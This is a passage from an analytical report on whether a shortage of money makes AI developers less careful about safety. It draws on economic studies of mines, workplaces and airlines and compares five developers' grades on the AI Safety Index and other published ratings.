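where p is the price of its product, q its output, κ the cost of an accident, A the number of accidents, R the price of safety equipment and E the amount it buys. Producing more causes more accidents. Equipment and training prevent them, but training also takes up time that workers could spend on production.

When the price of a company's product rises, the company produces more and trains less, both of which lead to more accidents. The higher price also improves its finances, so it can get equipment more cheaply, which prevents some accidents. The total number of accidents could therefore rise or fall. If the company's finances improve for a reason unrelated to its own sales, it buys more equipment but has no new reason to produce more or train less, so it has fewer accidents. Charles and colleagues tested the model on American metal mines by comparing a rise in the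 price of a mine's own metal with a rise in the price of a metal that the same owner produced elsewhere.

Advertising profits fund Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division whether or not the next model comes out on time. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling their models, so the more they earn, the more each week of delay costs them. A dollar of advertising profit should therefore do more for safety than a dollar of revenue from selling models. This distinction is only approximate, though, because Google also uses Gemini in its search engine, so a late model could reduce its advertising revenue too.

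Pressure to launch quickly and a shortage of cash can also reinforce each other, because money lost to delay matters more to a company that is short of it. Suppose the delay costs only $100 million, which makes the full cost of the test $150 million. A company with plenty of cash would run the test, because it avoids $200 million of expected harm. A company short of cash that values a dollar now as much as two later would count the cost as $300 million and skip the test.

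### When managers have money to spare

The companies described so far have all done what was best for their owners. Managers may want something else, such as a bigger company or the fame of launching first. Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers have more freedom to pursue such goals when the business produces more cash than it can use well. They don't need to ask investors for money, so investors have fewer chances to examine their plans. A fast-growing company with no spare cash has to go back to investors regularly, and each time investors can examine its managers and projects before deciding what to pay.

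Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold during the 1970s, and the companies kept spending heavily on exploration even after the returns had become too low to justify it. They also bought retail and office equipment businesses that they had little idea how to run. Mark Zuckerberg's bet on AI models that nobody had yet seen is at least the kind of decision that Jensen thought spare cash made possible.

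Jensen defined "free cash flow" as the cash left over after a company has paid for every project worth doing. The negative free cash flow that Alphabet and Meta reported in late 2026 also includes spending on any projects that weren't worth doing, so it doesn't show that their managers lacked spare cash in Jensen's sense.

He was writing about waste and did not discuss safety. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company constantly at risk of running out of money may have to operate very efficiently, which could also reduce injuries. In the example, suppose the test costs $50 million, prevents $200 million of expected losses and causes no delay. Managers with spare cash might still skip it because they find it tiresome, while managers who need new money might have to justify skipping it to investors.

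This is the weakest of the five mechanisms when applied to AI safety. Investors mainly want profit and may well press for a faster launch. Spare cash also lets managers who care about safety spend more on it than investors would like. These managers could run the $50 million test even if the delay cost $300 million. Whether a rich parent company makes a developer more or less careful therefore depends a good deal on what its managers want.

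### Telling the mechanisms apart

New money is the most useful thing to watch, but its source matters. If an independent developer raises a large sum from investors while its sales stay flat, it is less short of cash and in about as much of a hurry as before, so it should resume tests it used to skip. If the money comes from booming sales, the developer also hurries more, which may cancel out the benefit. Investors tend to give the most when sales are booming, as with Anthropic in 2026, so the effects of extra cash and extra hurry are hard to separate.

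The kind of precaution a developer neglects is another clue. If it publishes its cheap system cards on time but drops its most expensive tests, it seems to be trying to save money.

Money could affect safety even if the two groups had equal safety records, because scarce cash could be making the independent developers less careful while weak outside discipline had the same effect on the parent-backed ones.

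| Mechanism | Independent developers | Parent-backed developers | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce cash | Drop expensive tests when cash runs low | Little effect, unless the parent sets a tight budget | Expensive tests return after new funding, even though sales have not changed |
| Little to lose | Ignore harm greater than the company's value | Ignore only harm greater than the parent's value | Care rises with the company's value, or after the law requires insurance |
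| Gambling near failure | Launch recklessly if debts approach the company's value | No effect while the parent is healthy | Only heavily indebted developers take such risks, and they stop once they have repaid the debt |
| Booming sales | Hurry when their own models are selling fast | Hurry less, unless the main business needs the model | Lapses increase as sales grow, even with plenty of cash |
| Spare cash | Face questions from investors at each funding round | Have more freedom to neglect safety, or to spend more on it | Conduct changes when a rich developer has to seek outside money |

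## Studies of other industries that isolated the effect of money

Economists have studied money and safety at American factories, mines and airlines. The more careful studies mostly found that accidents become slightly less common when a company has more to spend. The best of them looked for an *outside shock* to cash, an event that makes some companies richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to how carefully they operate. The burst water main in the landlord example was such a shock.

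### Three shocks to American workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw combined a government survey of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with companies' accounts. Their data covered 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. On average, employers recorded about four injuries or illnesses a year for every 100 workers.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplaces whose owners had more cash had fewer injuries. But when they compared each workplace only with itself in other years, it had no fewer injuries in the years when its owner had more cash. Some lasting difference between the richer and poorer companies, perhaps in their managers or equipment, probably explains the richer companies' better record. A comparison of Google DeepMind with OpenAI could mislead for the same reason.

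The link between debt and injuries was more robust. When a company's debts rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. Debt predicted later injuries but not earlier ones, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw didn't treat this as strong evidence, because companies choose how much to borrow. A fast-growing company, for instance, may take out loans and hire inexperienced workers at the same time.

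They therefore turned to three outside shocks. The first was a tax holiday in 2004, when Congress let American companies bring home their foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies brought home $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces whose owners had made profits abroad with similar workplaces whose owners had not. After the holiday, injuries at the first group fell by about 2.4% relative to the second. This is the most convincing of the three tests, because injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically beforehand. Cohn and Wardlaw found no sign that companies had moved jobs to safer workplaces instead of making the old ones safer, but they could not rule out a change in the kind of work done within each workplace.

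The second shock was the financial crisis. Lending dried up from August 2007, so companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 had to find the money to repay it, while companies whose debt was due later did not. Most companies had fixed these dates before anyone expected a crisis. Injuries rose by about 3% at companies with a lot of debt due, relative to the others. But the two groups worked in different industries, and their injury rates had been moving differently before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched the groups again on one characteristic at a time, the result was in the same direction each time, though in one case it could have been due to chance.

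The third was the price of oil, which rose from around $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s. Cohn and Wardlaw studied workplaces that did not produce oil but belonged to companies that did. A high oil price gives these companies more money to spend on such workplaces without changing the work done there. A doubling of the price was associated with about 2% fewer injuries. The study's main weakness is its small sample of 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies.

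Cohn and Wardlaw's own main estimates are larger, between 8.4% and 11.9%. These are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets, several times the change caused by the tax holiday or the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much each shock changed cash flow, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The three results are more persuasive together than separately because the shocks hit largely different companies, so any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern three times. The tax holiday and the oil price shock also had a stronger effect on companies with more debt, which a shortage of money should affect most.

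Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* examined 5,492 government inspections of 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies broke fewer safety rules, and companies with more debt generally did too. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study counted broken rules, not injuries, and that a company short of money may cut precautions that no rule requires. Similarly, an AI developer could publish every document its safety framework calls for while dropping tests that the framework doesn't mention.

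### Metal prices and mine injuries

The mining study by Charles and colleagues shows that the source of the money matters as much as the amount. They used the quarterly reports that American metal mines must file with their safety regulator, from 1983 to 2015, and the world prices of 16 metals.

Changes in world prices make good outside shocks because no American mine is big enough to influence them. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia needed foreign currency and sold so much aluminium abroad that the price fell.

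Charles and colleagues found that when the price of the metal a mine produced rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5% in the next quarter. Government inspectors also found about 1.3% more safety violations. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, rose too, which suggests that workers were not simply reporting more injuries because their jobs were secure. Injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months, so new recruits, who have more accidents, could not explain the whole increase.

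The mines therefore became more dangerous as they made more money. To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more money to spend at the gold mine but no new reason to speed up production there.

Injuries at a mine fell by about 0.2% when the average price of the metals from other mines owned by the same company rose by 10%. Charles and colleagues repeated the test with the price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the first result came from metal prices in general.

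A simple comparison of rich and poor mines would mix these two effects. Because the rush to produce more had the larger effect, richer mines might appear more dangerous, and someone could wrongly conclude that a shortage of money does no harm. The same mistake is possible when comparing AI developers. Anthropic in 2026 was like a gold mine when gold is expensive, while Google DeepMind's advertising money is like a mine's income from silver.

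A mine's own price had five or six times the effect of its sisters' prices, but hurry may not matter five or six times as much as cash. The study's main weakness is that the data don't show how much of the silver money reached the gold mine. If the company passed on only a small part of it, each dollar that arrived may have prevented many more injuries than the estimate suggests. The test also covered only about a quarter of the observations, because most mines had no sister mine in the data that produced another metal.

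Charles and colleagues also compared standalone mines with mines in larger groups. A 10% rise in the price of a mine's own metal raised the injury rate by about 0.7% at standalone mines and 1.6% at mines in larger groups, a difference only just large enough to suggest that it wasn't chance. Their explanation is that standalone mines were more often short of money, so a higher price helped them pay for safety as well as giving them a reason to hurry. Mines in larger groups already had access to money, so the higher price mainly gave them a reason to hurry. If AI developers behave similarly, a boom in demand for AI could damage safety more at the richest of them.

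### Airlines, trucks and nuclear plants

Older studies mostly lacked outside shocks. They compared companies' accidents with their profits or other signs of financial health, and they disagree.

The disagreement is clearest for airlines. Golbe (1986) compared 11 American airlines in the 1960s and found no reliable link between profits and accidents. If anything, the more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying*, points out that airline accidents are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a real effect.

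*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986, which had nearly 1,000 accidents in that period. It measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. When an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate was about 7.4% lower the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

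The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own average. This would not happen if the effect arose only because some airlines had consistently better managers, who both made more money and ran safer airlines. But profits do not change at random, and whatever reduced an airline's profits in a particular year may also have made its flights more dangerous.

The effect was strongest at small airlines, and the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator may watch them more closely. If the first explanation is right, money should have little effect on safety at the five AI developers, since all of them are large or have large owners. The second explanation gives less reason to expect this, because AI developers have no regulator comparable to the one that inspects airlines.

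Rose also studied less serious events from 1981 to 1986, such as near-collisions. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of what goes wrong, so a high count can be a sign of care. The same problem arises with AI developers that publish a lot.

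The evidence from other studies is just as mixed. Golbe and Filer describe several of them:

- Golbe's earlier study of railways, from 1983, found weaker safety records at companies in financial difficulty.
- Talley and Bossert (1990) found that airlines' profits were related to what they spent on maintenance, but that maintenance spending had no significant link with accidents.
- Feinstein (1989) measured the financial strength of nuclear plants' owners by their bond ratings, which are judgments of how likely they are to repay their debts. He found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety.
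- Beard (1992) did find a significant link in trucking. Cohn and Wardlaw report that trucking companies with higher share values broke fewer rules at roadside inspections.

Talley and Bossert's result deserves the most attention because it concerns the steps by which a shortage of money could lead to accidents. A company short of money may cut its safety budget without having more accidents, either because the spending did little good or because the harm takes years to appear. The same could be true of AI developers that shorten their tests.

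### Pressure on profitable companies

Profitable companies can also face financial pressure. Analysts forecast the profits of publicly traded companies, and a company that falls even slightly short can lose a large part of its value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its profit per share for a quarter in 2004 was one cent below the forecast.

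Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) used injury data from 2002 to 2011 to compare companies that met or barely beat their earnings forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Managers who only just reach a target have often taken extra steps to do so, such as putting off spending. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just reached the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, which is a difference of roughly 12%.

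Spending cuts and heavier workloads may explain the extra injuries. Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut spending that was easy to postpone, a category that includes training and supervision. Injuries were also higher where each employee produced more, which suggests longer hours or faster work.

Caskey and Ozel had no outside shock to study, so companies that just reach their forecasts may differ from others in ways unrelated to pressure. But their comparison group included companies doing both better and worse than expected, so the result can't simply mean that badly performing companies are more dangerous.

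A study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This suggests that a company that has clearly missed its target may be safer than one that could still reach it. Comparing the average safety of rich and poor companies would not reveal this.

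Alphabet and Meta have such forecasts to meet, so the parent-backed developers are a poor example of what companies do without financial pressure. Anthropic and SpaceX have faced the same kind of pressure since they went public in 2026. OpenAI is still private and has no such forecasts to meet.

Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker where injuries cost companies more: in states with expensive compensation for injured workers, in industries with strong unions, and among companies that relied on government contracts that a poor safety record could put at risk. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that even an ordinary injury costs the company about $99,000, though they advise caution about the figure. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company that made it, so AI developers may have less reason than these employers to resist financial pressure.

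### How parent companies share out money

The oil test and the mining study both rely on the assumption that a parent company spends some of the money from one business on another. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, tested this assumption by studying the non-oil divisions of oil-producing companies after oil prices collapsed in 1986. The collapse cut the companies' income from oil but gave these divisions no obvious reason of their own to invest less.

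The sample contained 26 large companies, including the chemical maker DuPont and the railway company Union Pacific. After the oil price fell, their non-oil divisions cut investment significantly compared with the typical company in the same industry. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, puts the average cut at 1.46% of a division's sales, or about $15 million for a division with $1 billion in sales. The cuts were mainly in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

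Lamont concluded that the divisions depended on each other for money. In 1985 the companies had plenty of cash and used oil profits to support weak businesses. In 1986 that support stopped, and the other divisions had to rely on their own earnings.

Schnure doubted that the companies had run short of cash. If a lack of cash had forced them to invest less, their cash flow should have fallen by more than their investment did. Only 12 of the 26 companies fitted this pattern. At six of the others, cash flow rose. DuPont cut its total investment by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by more than $750 million. The 26 companies' combined holdings of cash and securities grew by more than a quarter in 1986, to $31.5 billion, and more than half the companies had enough to buy back their own shares. Schnure found only two companies that were clearly short of money, and both had probably been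 short before oil prices fell. He thought most of the companies had cut investment because they saw fewer projects worth paying for.

Schnure's figures are strong evidence against the idea that these companies had no choice, but they do less to explain why the non-oil divisions cut back more than other companies in the same industries. Head office may have given them less money when its main business was doing badly, even though it still had plenty. *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) also suggests that divisions depend on each other. It found that investment by the smallest division of a diversified company was significantly related to the cash flow of the other divisions.

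Alphabet's bank balance therefore does not show how much Google DeepMind can spend. If advertising income fell sharply, Alphabet could cut the lab's budget while still holding tens of billions of dollars. If Schnure is right, Alphabet might do so even if it were not short of cash. The lab could then have to choose between testing and other work, like an independent developer whose investors had lost interest.

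Meta's AI division looks more exposed than Google DeepMind. It relies heavily on advertising profits and has only recently begun to sell subscriptions, so it resembles the subsidised divisions that suffered most in 1986. Google DeepMind's models also earn money through Google's cloud business, which would give Alphabet a reason to keep funding them.

However, these labs differ from the divisions that Lamont studied because AI is now central to both parents' plans. In a bad year, either parent might protect its AI lab and cut something else. Safety testing could still lose out inside the lab, where it competes with the training of new models for the same staff and computing power. Lamont measured spending on buildings and equipment, not how divisions treated their safety staff.

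### What the AI comparison lacks

Most of these effects are small. The tax holiday changed injuries by 2% to 3%, and Caskey and Ozel found a difference of about 12%. Economists could detect effects this small only because they had hundreds or thousands of workplaces to compare, whereas there are five AI developers.

Suppose critics documented 40 safety lapses, and each was equally likely to happen at a parent-backed or an independent developer. Chance alone would usually produce an uneven split. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if one group had about twice as many lapses as the other, at least 27 against 13. If financial pressure raised the number of lapses by 12%, the expected split would be only 21 to 19, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

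A few events can also distort the record of a whole group. After the American government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, 19 new jet airlines started flying. Rose reports that between 1979 and 1986 their passengers had about a one in 870,000 chance of dying on a flight, against one in 11.8 million at established airlines. The reported risk was nearly 14 times as high at the new airlines, but only three of them had any passenger deaths within the United States, each in a single accident. xAI could distort the independent developers' record in the same way.

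Injuries are also much easier to count than AI developers' safety lapses. American employers have to keep a log of injuries, and most people would agree on whether a worker has broken an arm, but not on whether a system card published three weeks late is as bad as a skipped test. Charles and colleagues could check their results against severe injuries, which mines can hardly conceal, whereas an AI developer can skip an internal test without anyone outside finding out.

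Finally, the changes in AI developers' finances, unlike a change in the price of silver, depended on the companies themselves. Investors hesitated over OpenAI and rushed to buy Anthropic's shares because of what they thought of each company, including how fast its sales were growing and perhaps how well its managers ran it. Those things could also affect safety directly.

A stock market crash that began elsewhere in the economy would make a better test. It could stop investors from funding OpenAI while leaving Alphabet with most of its profits. A slump in advertising would instead hurt Google and Meta first. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the closest example so far, because most of SpaceX's operating profit comes from satellite internet, which has little to do with Grok. But SpaceX's AI business also signed large contracts to rent computing power to its rivals, so money was not the only thing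 that changed.

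## Safety grades of parent-backed and independent developers

On the AI Safety Index, the independent developers have slightly better grades on average than the parent-backed ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But with only five companies, chance could easily have produced a gap this small. The independent developers also do better on two of three other published ratings and worse on the third.

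### How reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. Its staff collect evidence on each company for 37 indicators, such as whether the company rewards people for reporting flaws in its models. For the Summer 2026 edition, they gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it. xAI did not, although it had answered before.

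Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each covering the areas they know best. Most are professors of computer science or specialists in AI policy. They judge companies against a fixed standard, not against each other, and can give some indicators much more weight than others. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0 points).

The indicators belong to six domains. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six results, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

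| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers grade | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | D- | C+ | D+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on standard safety tests, protection of users, past incidents, military use | B- | C | F | C | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for finding and handling dangerous abilities | B- | C+ | D | C | C- |
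| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | D+ | F | D | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and protection for staff who report problems | B | C | F | C- | D+ |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | B+ | B- | D | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 37 | | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

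Anthropic's 2.66 is only a C+, and it is the best result of all nine companies in the index.

### Comparing the two groups

Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67, and the three independent developers average 1.86. The richer group scores about 0.2 points lower, which is less than the difference between a C and a C+.

Within the independent group, Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, ten times the gap between the independent and parent-backed groups. How a company is funded is therefore a poor predictor of its grade.

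The result also depends on which companies are compared. The index grades four others: the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, the French developer Mistral, and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Either adding these four or leaving out Meta reverses the order of the two groups.

| Companies compared | Parent-backed average | Independent average | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
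| The five developers | 1.67 | 1.86 | Independent, by about 0.2 |
| Without Meta | 2.01 | 1.86 | Parent-backed, by about 0.15 |
| Without xAI | 1.67 | 2.47 | Independent, by about 0.8 |
| With xAI counted as parent-backed | 1.33 | 2.47 | Independent, by about 1.1 |
| All nine, with Alibaba Cloud as parent-backed | 1.40 | 1.21 | Parent-backed, by about 0.2 |
| All nine, with DeepSeek as parent-backed too | 1.17 | 1.36 | Independent, by about 0.2 |

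Two of these companies are hard to classify as parent-backed or independent. SpaceX had owned xAI for four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the reviewers' criticism of xAI's testing concerned Grok 4, a model from before the purchase, so it makes more sense to count xAI as independent. DeepSeek was funded by a Chinese hedge fund whose founder also started DeepSeek. The fund resembles a parent company in some ways and an investor in others, and the overall result for the nine companies depends on how it is classified.

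Based on the published letter grades, the independent developers average higher than the parent-backed ones in five of the six domains. The exception is Risk Assessment, where the parent-backed developers average 1.80 and the independent ones 1.77. This domain covers testing, where a shortage of money should show most, so if the shortage were doing much damage, the parent-backed developers should have a clear lead here. Parent-backed Google DeepMind has the same C+ in this domain as the independent Anthropic and OpenAI.

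Reviewers also noticed that none of the nine companies ran a *human uplift trial* on the models that the index covers. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, by comparing people who can use the model with people who can't. These trials need volunteers and supervision, and are presumably expensive. Google DeepMind and Meta could easily have paid for one, so a lack of money can't explain why those two companies didn't run one.

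### How often chance would give the same result

A *permutation test* is a way to check whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance. Two of the five developers, Google DeepMind and Meta, are parent-backed, and there are ten ways to pick two scores from five. If funding has nothing to do with safety grades, each of those ten pairs is equally likely to belong to the parent-backed developers.

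If the grades had matched the hypothesis perfectly, Google DeepMind and Meta would have taken the top two places. Ranking the five companies at random would produce that result one time in ten. Researchers usually dismiss chance as an explanation only if it would produce such a result no more than one time in twenty, so no set of grades for these companies could meet that standard.

The grades are far from a perfect match for the theory that rich parents make developers safer. Of the ten possible pairs of developers, six have an average grade at least as high as that of Google DeepMind and Meta, the parent-backed pair, counting that pair itself. The other five are Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and OpenAI with Google DeepMind or Meta. The opposite theory, that rich parents make developers less safe, fits the grades little better, because five of the ten pairs, again counting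 the parent-backed pair, have an average that is the same or lower.

A larger sample would make this comparison more reliable. Three parent-backed and three independent developers can be grouped in only 20 ways, so even a perfect split between them would occur by chance one time in twenty. The index covers nine companies, with Alibaba Cloud as the third parent-backed developer, which gives 84 possible groups of three. Thirty of those groups score at least as high as the parent-backed group, so a group picked at random would do as well more than a third of the time.

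A shortage of money may still affect safety grades. If it lowered every independent developer's score by 0.3 points, a full step on the grading scale, nobody could detect the effect in a group whose scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. A permutation test also accounts only for chance, so it would not reveal a confounder, such as founders who cared more about safety in the first place.

### Three other ratings

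**SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks.** *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores cover only what companies promise, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". Among the independent developers, Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and xAI 16%, an average of 27.7%. Among the parent-backed developers, Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, an average of 20.5%.

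Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is unusual. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes in more detail how a disaster might happen and how it will monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, lower than even xAI's 16%.

Six of the twelve frameworks come from companies that can draw on profits from a large business: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Naver. These frameworks average 17%. The five from independent developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and two smaller start-ups, Cohere and Magic) average 20%. The twelfth comes from G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is hard to classify, but the independent developers have the higher average whichever group includes it.

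Cohere and Magic scored only 8% and 11%. This could be the same pattern seen among American airlines, where profits mattered most for safety at small companies. But small start-ups also tend to build less capable models, so they have less reason to write detailed rules for dangerous models.

**The White House commitments.** In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the US government to take eight kinds of precaution. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether it kept these promises, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. xAI had not signed the commitments.

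Both independent developers have higher safety grades than both parent-backed ones, the least favorable ranking for the hypothesis that is possible with four companies. But any of six pairs could have taken the top two places, so this result would occur by chance one time in six. The comparison also leaves out xAI, the developer most likely to have lowered the independent average.

Part of the gap comes from three indicators on protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Meta met none of these, but at the time it let anyone download the weights of its main models, so it had little to protect. Without the three indicators, Google ties with Anthropic at 22 out of 27, and Meta has 20.

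One of Wang and colleagues' indicators, which relates closely to money, is whether each company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority to deal with misuse of its products. Google met this indicator, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not. Google's result fits the hypothesis, but the only other company to pass was Inflection, a start-up funded by investors.

Wealth was a poor predictor of rank in the rest of the list. Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, came last with 4 out of 30, though it had signed later than the others. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, predicted rank much better. The top six places went to its six members: Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

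*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. On this index, the parent-backed developers (Google and Meta) scored higher on average than the independent ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI), by 36 to 31.7.

This rating is the least useful for the question because many of its indicators, such as the sources of a model's training data and the water its data centres used, have little to do with safety. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, ten of the companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the key facts about their environmental impact.

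The parent-backed developers also had an advantage, since Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own report for the index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google, Meta and OpenAI did so, but the researchers had to compile the reports on Anthropic and xAI themselves. Anthropic still came first of the five. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before.

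| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | White House commitments | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% | 35 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Not scored | 14 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last two columns) | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% | 41 |
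| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% | 31 |
| Independent average | 1.86 | 27.7% | 81.7% | 31.7 |
| Parent-backed average | 1.67 | 20.5% | 71.7% | 36.0 |
| Pairs that score at least as high as the parent-backed pair | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

The two parent-backed developers, Google DeepMind and Meta, score below some independent developers and above others. Anthropic scores higher than both in all four ratings, and OpenAI scores higher than Meta in all four. xAI comes last of the five companies in every rating that includes it. The ratings differ on companies whose scores are close, such as Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI's list or Anthropic and OpenAI on the White House commitments.

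The four ratings overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ratings would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the grading. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the commitments study and the transparency index.

### The trouble with grading documents

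The main objection to using these four ratings here is that they all depend on what companies choose to write down. A developer could earn a good grade for thorough documents while cutting its tests, and a careful but secretive developer could earn a bad one. SaferAI rates companies as if they will keep every promise. It gave xAI credit for its framework, which promised to share test results, even though, as Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card.

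The independent developers' lead on the AI Safety Index hardly changes when Information Sharing is left out, so openness alone does not explain it. Based on the letter grades, the independent group is ahead by 0.20 points across all six domains and by 0.17 across the other five. It is ahead by 0.22 in Current Harms, where reviewers mostly consider how models perform in tests and what has gone wrong in real use.

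Those tests are not very demanding, however; reviewers described passing them as clearing "basic functionality". Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a newer rating that compares how models behave when they act on their own as agents. Results differed widely and were worst among models whose weights anyone can download. This kind of rating does not rely on documents that may flatter the developer, but a model can behave well even if its developer tested it carelessly.

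xAI's failure to answer the survey probably lowered its grade. Reviewers had less evidence to go on, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. But this can't explain why the independent group is ahead. If xAI lost points by staying silent, the group's true average is higher than 1.86, and the hypothesis looks worse. xAI might instead have been hiding something bad, but its score would have to fall from 0.65 to about 0.06 before the two groups tied. Nor would answers to a survey have changed the reports behind its F in Current Harms, which say that people used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children.

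The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, in compiling its index, it can't verify what companies report about themselves and must assume they are telling the truth. When a company doesn't mention a precaution, reviewers often can't tell whether the precaution is missing or undisclosed. The institute also says that the index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document, and that it probably understates harm to the public, because standard tests don't capture outcomes such as self-harm after conversations with a chatbot.

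The reviewers' judgement adds more uncertainty. The seven reviewers choose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. A small disagreement would matter, because the gap between the groups would have closed if Meta's overall grade had been a C- instead of a D+.

For a study of money, the most important omission from the ratings is spending. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute does not grade it. None of the four ratings measures how many people or how much computing power a developer devotes to safety. A company short of cash could cut both without changing its published policies. Some actions that earn credit cost almost nothing, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for AI or endorsing a public statement about superintelligence.

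### Grades from a time of plenty

None of the five developers was clearly short of money when the institute stopped collecting material in June 2026. The AI Safety Index therefore compares companies with different kinds of owner more than companies with different amounts of cash, which further weakens it as evidence on whether a shortage of money makes developers less safe.

xAI is the independent developer most likely to have been short of money before that date, and it has the worst grade of the five. That fits the hypothesis, but a single company can have a bad record for many reasons.

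OpenAI should provide a better test, because the next edition of the index should be the first to cover its struggle to raise money since September 2026. But a lower grade would be hard to interpret, because the reviewers would also be judging newer models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists releases from OpenAI, xAI and Meta that came out between the close of evidence for the summer grades and late July.

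## Safety lapses of the same kind at richer and poorer developers

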